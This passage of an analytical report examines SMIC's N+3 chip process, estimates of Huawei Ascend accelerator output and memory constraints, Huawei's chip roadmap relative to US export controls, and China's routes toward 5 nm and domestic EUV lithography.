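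The label "5 nm-class" came from a news report in November 2025, before either teardown. The report gave a density of about 125 million transistors per square millimetre and compared N+3 to a 5 nm process from Samsung. *Kirin 9030* (Chen, 2025) traced the density figure to a post on the Chinese social network Weibo from eight months earlier. The measured density is 9 per cent lower than that figure.

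Calling N+3 a 5 nm process would be generous even if its density were 125 million transistors per square millimetre, since TSMC's N5 has 137.6 million. Analysts long assumed about 171 million for N5, because they multiplied TSMC's 7 nm density by the 1.8-fold improvement the company had advertised. Angstronomics corrected this by measuring transistors in an Apple phone chip. N+3 is 34 per cent less dense than the assumed N5 and 18 per cent less dense than the real one. Its density is about halfway from N7's to N5's, but only a fifth of the way from N6's to N5's.

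Huawei reports even higher densities, about 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for its successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance* (2026). Taken at face value, the first figure would make N+3 denser than TSMC's 5 nm process, which both teardowns rule out. Huawei calls these densities "equivalent", so they are useful only for comparing one Huawei chip with another.

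The increase to 238 million comes from stacking rather than from a finer process. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026, consists of two dies bonded face to face. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the other, which holds most of the memory, on N+2. Neither company has confirmed this. If it is right, SMIC's best process in phones was still N+3 in the autumn of 2026, as it had been a year earlier.

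### What a finished chip cannot show

Teardowns don't reveal N+3's yield, because chips on sale have already passed their tests. SMIC may have discarded one die or five for each good one, and the good ones would look the same under a microscope. Krishnamurthy wrote that N+3 "is expected to face significant yield challenges", but he inferred this from the number of patterning steps, not from defect counts. His reasoning is sound but doesn't provide a yield percentage.

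Guesses based on Huawei's product range are weaker evidence. Within the Mate 90 range, Huawei puts the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro only in the most expensive models, and IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, a Chinese news report, repeats a suggestion that this is because few of the chips survive packaging. But phone makers often save a new chip for their most expensive phones anyway.

heise online calls N+3 expensive and probably dependent on subsidies. The extra masks and scanner time do add cost, but a teardown doesn't show what SMIC pays for them, what it charges Huawei, or how many wafers it processes each month. A phone on general sale proves that SMIC can make the chip in commercial quantities, but that could mean a few thousand wafers a month or tens of thousands.

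Microscopy also provides little evidence about the machines SMIC used. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning but could not determine the wavelength of light, and they did not attribute any layer to EUV. The main reason to conclude that SMIC did without EUV is that nobody has been able to sell it the machines. The signs of quadruple patterning support this conclusion, since a fab with EUV would have an easier way to print 32.5 nm lines. Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*, reports Huawei's claim about the Kirin 9050 Pro, which likewise concerns the parts in the chip and leaves open whose equipment made them.

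It is unclear whether SMIC can make AI chips on N+3, because both firms examined a phone processor, and this is the largest uncertainty for export controls. Random defects spoil a larger share of large dies than of small ones, and the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B has 4.75 times the area of the Kirin 9030. If 80 per cent of Kirin 9030 dies had no defects, about 35 per cent of dies the size of the 910B's would have none. If 60 per cent of the phone dies had none, the figure for the larger dies would be 9 per cent. An AI chip also runs at hundreds of watts for months at a time, which strains its wiring much more than phone use does, and it might need faster cells than the one kind found in the Kirin 9030.

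## 2026: how many AI chips China can make

For export controls, the number of AI accelerators China can make in a year matters more than the density of SMIC's best process. Neither SMIC nor Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators lead the Chinese market, publishes that number. Estimates of Huawei's output range from 200,000 to about 800,000 for 2025, and from 250,000 to 2 million for 2026. Analysts calculate most of these estimates from the same few quantities, so readers can see where they differ.

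### From wafers to accelerators

The calculation starts with the number of wafers a fab processes:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield / dies per accelerator

A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 450 phone chips the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030 (140 square millimetres), allowing for incomplete dies at the edge. Accelerators use much larger dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, has two of about 665 square millimetres. Its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400, according to Epoch AI (2026), an American research institute. A wafer holds roughly 80 of the 910C's dies or 143 of the 950's.

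Packaging yield is the share of accelerators that still work after packaging joins the dies to each other and to their memory. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent for the 910C.

A separate calculation for memory divides the available HBM stacks by the number each accelerator needs. The lower of the two results determines the output.

### Yield and die size

Fabs lose many chips to small defects, such as a stray particle or a broken wire, that land more or less at random across the wafer. If a wafer has an average of D defects per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres has A × D of them on average. The chance that it has none is

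yield = exp(−A × D)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If 70 per cent of the 140-square-millimetre phone chips work, D is about 0.25. The same defect density gives a yield of 36 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre die and 18 per cent for a 665-square-millimetre one. Epoch AI, starting from a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with the same 70 per cent yield, gets 12 per cent for a die of 800, close to the largest a lithography machine can expose.

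The accelerator counts below leave out packaging losses:

| Phone chip yield (140 mm²) | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Ascend 950s per wafer | Ascend 910Cs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 4% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 36% | 18% | 26 | 7 |
| 90% | 74% | 61% | 53 | 24 |

If SMIC's phone-chip yield rises from 50 to 90 per cent, each wafer produces 80 per cent more working phone chips but 16 times as many working 910Cs. Huawei could probably supply its phone business at any yield in that range, so phones on sale are weak evidence that SMIC can make accelerators economically.

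The formula somewhat understates usable output because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because Huawei can sell some flawed accelerators with the faulty cores switched off. CSIS reported a yield of about 20 per cent for fully functional chips on SMIC's 7 nm process, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If that figure refers to the 665-square-millimetre die, it corresponds to a 71 per cent yield for a phone chip, which is respectable for a fab without EUV.

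In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because large dies have low yields. Huawei seems to have responded to the same problem by shrinking the die. At a phone-chip yield of 70 per cent, a wafer produces about three and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs, and the advantage is larger at lower yields. SMIC makes the 950PR, the first version of the chip, on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei said in September that systems built from 950s were in large-scale commercial use. N+3 is therefore good enough for accelerators with medium-sized dies, though making them this way may still be expensive.

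### How many wafers

Estimates of China's advanced wafer production for roughly the same date differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis published its estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, gives figures from the Wall Street Journal.

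| Source | Published | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | February 2026 | China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm | Under 20,000 |
| Wall Street Journal, via 聯合新聞網 | July 2026 | China's output of advanced wafers | About 30,000 in 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026 |
| CSIS, via Wccftech | 2025 | SMIC's target for 7 nm | 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
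| Tom's Hardware | May 2026 | Capacity at 22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; at least 50,000–60,000 in 2026 |

The two newspapers report output, the CSIS figure is a target, and SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, meaning what the machines could process if the fab ran them fully on advanced chips. A fab can have capacity long before it has the customers, recipes or staff to use it. The figures also cover different nodes. If Tom's Hardware is right that everything at 22 nm and below came to at most 50,000 wafers in 2025, SemiAnalysis's 45,000 leaves little room for SMIC's 14 nm production, although Patel and colleagues call their figure conservative.

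SMIC also has to split these wafers between AI chips and phone chips. Huawei hoped to sell 60 million phones in 2024. Making a chip the size of the Kirin 9030 for each one would take about 16,000 wafers a month at a 70 per cent yield, which is most of the output that Nikkei reported for the whole country. Patel and colleagues say that accelerators get only a small share of SMIC's capacity because phone chips make better business sense. They argue that Huawei could move wafers to AI without leaving China short of phones, since Xiaomi and Oppo buy their processors from TSMC. That argument is weaker after November 2026, when the United States tightened its foundry rule. If TSMC can no longer easily make phone chips for Chinese designers, they will want SMIC's wafers too.

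### The process spreads beyond SMIC

Other Chinese firms are preparing to make similar chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry business. SMIC is granting the licences at the government's direction, even though they help a competitor. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Beijing was encouraging chip firms to license processes and technology to one another.

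Huawei is building its own fabs. The Financial Times reported that three were under construction, with a combined capacity greater than SMIC's output on comparable lines at the time, according to a summary in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. One was due to start production by the end of 2025 and the others in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

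By August 2026 these plans had changed little. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic. A licence gives Hua Hong the process recipe, but the company still needs suitable scanners and has to reduce its own defects. Its existing lines were already running at 102.8 per cent of rated capacity, so moving them to 7 nm would mean turning away customers for older chips.

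Licensing makes it harder for the United States to slow production by listing individual companies. The rule on advanced-node fabs covers any Chinese plant that makes such chips, but a supplier has to know what the plant makes, and more plants will now be able to switch to advanced chips.

Nikkei's sources described a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The Journal reported a goal of more than 500,000 in total by 2030, about 17 times the Journal's figure for 2025. TrendForce notes that equipment restrictions make it uncertain whether China can expand that far.

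### Memory as a separate limit

At a phone-chip yield of 70 per cent, 10,000 wafers a month would supply the dies for about 2.5 million Ascend 950s a year. Making them all 950DTs, the version that uses fast memory, would take about 12 million HBM stacks, at four per accelerator and allowing for packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected the memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million in 2026.

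Until then Huawei had relied on foreign memory. By SemiAnalysis's count, Chinese firms had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. It delivered 7 million, more than half the stockpile, in the month BIS allowed between announcing the HBM controls in December 2024 and requiring compliance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

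CXMT has found HBM hard to make. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT's HBM3E was in risk production, an early run before a maker has fully qualified the process. Foreign makers already sell this generation in volume. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its stacks worked, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's stacks performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

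Yields are low partly because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers succeeds 95 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of the stacks work, but if each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, only 27 per cent do. CXMT's production is hard to forecast because a modest improvement in each layer's success rate could more than double its output of good stacks.

CXMT is also expanding its HBM production, from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. It is building a packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each of these rates only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Together, these assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three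 quarters. Ignoring the delay could produce an estimate of almost a million accelerators from the same data.

Huawei says it has designed two kinds of HBM itself but does not name the manufacturer. CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3. XMC, a smaller foundry in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, though Tom's Hardware found no confirmation of production. Epoch AI nevertheless assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

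It is also unclear whether the memory in the 950PR is really HBM, as Huawei calls it. It supplies only 1,600 GB/s, half the 910C's bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this view, since the memory modules seem to sit too far from the processor for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has found a way around the HBM shortage for half its accelerators. However, the lower bandwidth slows text generation. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, a 950PR can produce at most 23 tokens a second for one user, against 57 for Nvidia's H20. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing the user's input, which depends more on arithmetic speed.

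Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's accelerators by where their memory comes from:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

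### Why the output estimates differ

Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the lowest figure for 2025 when he told Congress in June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). McGuire, the former US official who later criticised the H200 approvals, collected the public estimates and added his own scenarios in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

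| Estimate | Published | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, from Chinese HBM alone |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, via McGuire | December 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | None given |
| McGuire's middle and high scenarios | December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 million or 2 million |
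| Wall Street Journal, via 聯合新聞網 | July 2026 | About 750,000 | About 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Much of the gap between the 2025 estimates comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues count every accelerator Huawei could finish, including those with dies TSMC unknowingly made for it and stockpiled Samsung memory. Kessler's estimate of what Huawei could make is easier to understand if he meant chips produced in China. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910 dies, while Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would then have to wait for memory. McGuire and Patel and colleagues can't both be right about SMIC, and neither account is based on published production data.

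Some of the spread in estimates comes from confusion about years. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators for 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave nearly that range for 2026, once the foreign memory had run out. McGuire also calls 800,000 double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

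Huawei's sales are a rough check on these estimates. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If it had sold 200,000 accelerators in 2025, the average price would have been $37,500, close to the roughly $40,000 Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. At 800,000 accelerators, it would have been about $9,400. The revenue fits the higher estimates much better, though it may include other equipment, which would inflate both averages.

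Huawei also announced in September 2026 that more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes" were in use (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). If each was the standard 384-chip system, they contain more than 384,000 accelerators. The total covers more than one year, so it does not disprove Kessler's figure for 2025 alone.

SemiAnalysis's low forecast for 2026 left out memory other than HBM. Patel and colleagues considered LPDDR but thought it unsuitable for leading models, whereas Huawei planned to use similar memory in half the chips it made that year. The later estimates agree on 1.5 million chips, but they are not independent. Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from press reports of Huawei's production plan, and the Journal's sources also described planned production. Actual production in 2026 could be lower.

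Estimates based on manufacturing capacity are much higher. With CSIS's target of 50,000 wafers a month and a 20 per cent yield, SMIC could make 400,000 910Cs a month, or 4.8 million a year. This assumes that SMIC uses all of that capacity for 910Cs, loses none in packaging and has almost 40 million HBM stacks.

### Signs of scarcity

Chinese buyers want more accelerators than Huawei can deliver. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company did "not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and would not expand abroad in earnest (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). The price of the 950PR had reportedly risen about 20 per cent by May, after DeepSeek released a model optimised for Ascend chips and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed orders.

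Other designers also need SMIC's 7nm capacity, which Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, the best-known of Huawei's Chinese rivals, set a target of 500,000 accelerators for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit the increase in Cambricon's output, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025).

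SMIC's results are weak evidence of how many AI chips China can make, because they cover the whole company, which mostly makes older chips. SMIC ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and has been raising prices. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, relayed an industry view that a severe capacity shortage would last until the middle or second half of 2028 (Global Times, 2026). But he had said in August that the surge in demand came mainly from AI-related products other than processors, such as power-management chips.

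It is unclear from the signs of shortage whether wafers or memory is the tighter limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity at advanced nodes would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider memory the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues note that when Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), they did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

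SMIC's yield could determine whether memory or wafer capacity limits production. If SMIC made all the dies for Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators, it would need about 10,000 wafers a month at a phone-chip yield of 70 per cent, and about 41,000 at 50 per cent. At 70 per cent, memory is the limit on almost any estimate of SMIC's capacity. At 50 per cent, accelerators would take nearly all the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025, leaving almost none for phones. Stocks of TSMC's dies reduce both wafer requirements for now. Memory and wafers could also limit production at the same time, since a designer that uses LPDDR instead of HBM still needs wafers.

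### Huawei's roadmap in TPP

Huawei has announced accelerators up to 2029. The table converts the speeds that Tom's Hardware lists into TPP, using the precision that gives the highest result.

| Chip | Planned release | TPP | TPP relative to H200 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Released 2023 | 15,840 | 1.0 | 4,800 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
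| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 9,600 |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-2027 | 32,000 | 2.0 | 2,400 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 3.5 | 14,400 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 7.1 | 38,400 |

The 960DT would be the first to match the H200, and its TPP would still be under the 21,000 ceiling that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of American chips. Tom's Hardware lists the 960DT at half the H200's speed because it uses Nvidia's figure with sparsity, which BIS does not count. Huawei has brought the 960's release forward by three quarters, so McGuire's forecast that no Huawei chip would beat the H200 before the end of 2027 may slightly underestimate Huawei.

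The later figures overstate how well Huawei's chips would perform in training. From the 960PR onwards, the highest TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits inference better. At 8 bits, the 970 reaches 28,800 and the 980 reaches 57,600. The TPP of 54,000 for Nvidia's B300 also comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so in 2028 the 970 would roughly match a chip that Nvidia sold in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The disputed chip counts change that share little, since even McGuire's high scenario of 2 million Ascends gives Huawei about 4 per cent. The counts matter more for China's own supply. If the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for sale to China by May 2026 were all H200s, they would provide as much TPP as Huawei's entire production that year.

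Total computing power may also rise less than the speed of each chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both the 950 and the 960 on N+3, so Huawei will have to get most of the extra speed from larger dies or more dies per accelerator. If the 960DT doubles the 950's speed only by using twice as much silicon, each wafer will supply half as many accelerators and the same total TPP.

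## Routes to 5 nm and beyond, and how long they might take

To get past N+3, Chinese firms are simultaneously trying to add patterning steps to their DUV processes, stack chips, and build their own EUV machines, which no one is allowed to sell them. Extra patterning and stacking both depend on the foreign DUV scanners already in Chinese fabs, so parts and servicing for those machines matter a great deal. Published forecasts range from 2028 to the 2040s, largely because forecasters are predicting different events.

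### More DUV patterning: N+4 and N+5

SMIC has not announced a successor to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner used their measurements of the Kirin 9030 to estimate what the next two processes could look like, and they call both theoretical.

| | N+3 | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| Cell height (nm) | 228 | 198 | 170 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
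| Closest foreign process | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, faster cells |

SMIC would probably start N+4 by removing one of the five signal wires that run through each cell between the power strips. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, it would have to halve the insulating gap between the cell's two types of transistor. Intel and TSMC did the same, but on processes that used EUV.

The wires above the transistors are a bigger obstacle. If the cell shrinks and the same number of wires must cross it, the pitch of the third wiring layer (M2) has to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm. DUV double patterning works only down to about 38 nm, so M2 would need quadruple patterning, which N+3 uses for only one wiring layer. M1, the layer below, would shrink to 36 nm and probably need quadruple patterning too. SMIC could instead relax M1 to 54 nm, with one wire per gate, but designers would have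 less freedom to route signals.

As the lines get closer together, more of the cuts that divide them into segments are too close to print in a single exposure, so the fab has to split the cuts among more masks. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible alone, but the steps together leave less room for error than the move from N+2 to N+3 did. Intel reached a 54 nm gate pitch without EUV on its 10 nm process, which went into volume production years late.

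N+5 would need a larger change. SMIC would move the power wiring, as Intel does on 18A, and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. To do this, a fab thins the finished wafer from behind, exposes the contacts, aligns new patterns to transistors on the other side and adds metal. The finest wires on the front could then relax to about 34 nm. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+5 to cost much more than foreign processes of similar density.

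They expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did, but give no dates. The first N+2 phone went on sale in August 2023 and the first N+3 phone in late 2025. Another gap of that length would put N+4 in phones in early 2028, so their judgement implies a later date. Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. According to TrendForce (2025), institutional investors had expected SMIC to finish developing a 5 nm process by 2025, at up to 50 per cent more per wafer than TSMC's and with yields as low as 33 per cent. The process that arrived that year was N+3. TrendForce also describes a patent from late 2023 in which SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, claims 5 nm-class results from quadruple patterning with DUV. The patent describes a method but does not show that a fab can run it at a useful yield.

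A denser process doesn't necessarily produce more AI chips. N+4 would fit about 22 per cent more copies of a design on each wafer than N+3. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). If SMIC's yield fell from 40 to 33 per cent on the new process, it would lose nearly all of that gain.

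David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner's projections suggest that further shrinking is physically possible, though it may cost too much. Dai's claim is consistent with the chips on sale, since Huawei's newest phone chip still uses N+3 a year after that process appeared.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have made laboratory versions of gate-all-around transistors, the type Intel uses on 18A. These transistors leak less current when off and can run at a lower voltage, so SMIC's chips would use less power if the company could mass-produce them. SMIC would still have to connect each transistor to wires 32 to 40 nm apart, and printing those wires with DUV would take as many steps as before. SMIC does not need the new design to reach 5 nm density, since TSMC kept fin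 transistors through its 3 nm processes.

### Stacking: Huawei's LogicFolding

Huawei's alternative is to shorten the wires instead of shrinking them, which cuts the time a signal takes to cross a chip. He Tingbo, who runs its chip business, presented the idea in May 2026 as the "Tau Scaling Law", after the Greek letter for signal delay. The main technique, LogicFolding, splits a block of circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face, so that a signal can go straight up to the other die instead of travelling sideways. Huawei expects to use the technique in its Ascend AI processors by 2030 and to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031*.

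The Kirin 9050 Pro was the first product. About 50 million connections, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, join its two dies, according to Amir. Each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, IT之家 reports, enough for about 54 million connections at that spacing, so they must cover nearly the whole surface. They are still sparse compared with ordinary wiring. On N+3, the silicon area per connection holds about 58 of the simplest logic gates. A designer can therefore fold a large block of circuits but can't freely place neighbouring gates on different dies.

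Huawei seems to have folded little logic in its first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The lower die is mostly cache memory and input/output circuits, according to the teardown described by Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. AMD has sold processors with stacked cache for years. The Kirin chip shows that Huawei can bond two dies at a fine spacing in a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence that Huawei can split a processor core across them, which is harder.

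Huawei says its AI unit does the same 29 trillion operations a second as its predecessor with 66 per cent less power, according to Global Times' *Huawei paper reveals denser Kirin 2026 chip consumes less energy* (2026). Most of the saving probably comes from cutting the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. The energy of each operation falls with the square of the voltage, so that cut alone would save about 58 per cent. Huawei also slowed the unit's clock by 63 per cent, so it needed about 2.7 times as many arithmetic circuits to do the same work. Shorter wires helped indirectly by leaving more time in each clock cycle for slower circuits, but the method uses a lot of extra silicon.

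Heat is harder to remove from a stack because heat from one die has to escape through or around the other. An earlier folded design from Huawei cut power by 25 per cent but shrank the area by 40 per cent, so power per square millimetre rose 24 per cent. Huawei says its newer designs avoid this. But AI accelerators draw far more power than phone chips, so the phone results don't show whether Huawei can fold its Ascend accelerators.

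Huawei's 2031 density target also can't be compared with a foundry's density, because Huawei adds up the transistors on both dies and divides by the area of one. Adding the second die therefore nearly doubles Huawei's figure even if the manufacturing process stays the same. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap to the standard formula and get 215 million transistors per square millimetre by 2030 and 295 million in 2031. They think the increase from 2030 to 2031 would require a third layer, some use of EUV, or much more aggressive DUV patterning.

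Foreign chips also look much denser when counted Huawei's way. AMD's MI450X accelerator, which has a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one, comes to 460 million in 2026, over 50 per cent more than Huawei's target for 2031. TSMC expects its own 1.4 nm process to be in mass production in 2028.

Stacking does not save wafers. The two dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro total 241 square millimetres, against about 140 for the Kirin 9030. But stacking lets Huawei make the memory on the older N+2 process and keep N+3 wafers for logic, and two small dies lose less to defects than one large one. That could help with a shortage of N+3 capacity, but not with a shortage of scanners, which both processes need.

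### The Shenzhen prototype

China's third option is to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. The team built it partly from components of old ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and copy them. Huawei coordinates the programme, which involves more than 3,000 researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

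The machine generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by the summer of 2026. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Two Chinese groups are working on stronger light sources. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a group that fires a solid-state laser at metal and turns 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent. The other group, at Harbin Institute of Technology, uses an electrical discharge and has reached around 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts from ASML's current sources.

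### Langdao Silex's light source

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a company founded in 2024 by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, displayed an EUV source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. Like ASML's source, it uses a laser to turn tiny droplets of molten metal into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Langdao says that the source produces more than 15 watts and that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese, but does not say whether that share is by number or by value.

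ASML introduced sources in the 250-watt class in 2018 and 2019. That is about 17 times the power Langdao has reported, and the gap is probably wider in practice. ASML measures power at the "intermediate focus", the point where the light leaves the source and enters the scanner's optics. Langdao has not said where it measures, but Tom's Hardware suspects in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that it is at the plasma, before any mirror has collected the light. The company's other figures are consistent with that, since a 1,000-watt laser with a conversion rate of 2 per cent would produce 20 watts at the plasma, not much more than the reported figure of just over 15. At that conversion rate, producing 250 watts even at the plasma would require a laser of about 12,500 watts.

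The light source's power limits how fast a machine can expose wafers. With a seventeenth of the light, each exposure takes about 17 times as long, but the scanner costs the same to build.

Langdao expects to commercialise its EUV source in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's supplier Cymer delivered about 11 watts in 2012, and sources in the 250-watt class followed six or seven years later. If Langdao kept that pace from a true 15 watts, it would have a commercial source in about 2032 or 2033. Unlike Cymer, Langdao knows which design worked, but it starts with less usable light than the 15-watt headline figure suggests.

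Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. This hardly conflicts with Langdao's forecast, which covers only a light source and not a complete scanner. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade Washington and its allies that the restrictions are useless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-funded projects need results to show. Both motives are reasons to discount Langdao's timetable, but not to doubt that its light source is real.

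Besides light, a scanner needs:

- **Mirrors.** Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors made of many thin layers. Even the best reflect only about 70 per cent of it. After 11 reflections, 2 per cent is left, which is why the source has to be so powerful.
- **Stages.** These carry the wafer and the mask and must move together quickly, with errors of about a nanometre.
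- **Photoresist.** This is the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese suppliers have under 1 per cent of the market even for the main DUV types and have barely started on EUV.
- **Masks and inspection tools.** EUV masks reflect light instead of letting it through, and a fab needs special equipment to find their defects.
- **Integration.** The parts have to work together for months with few stoppages. ASML's machines contain more than 100,000 components and run on millions of lines of software.

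ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and some, such as the optics maker Zeiss, already led the world in their fields before EUV. A Chinese machine that still needed Japanese photoresist would also remain exposed to export controls.

### Forecasting from ASML's history

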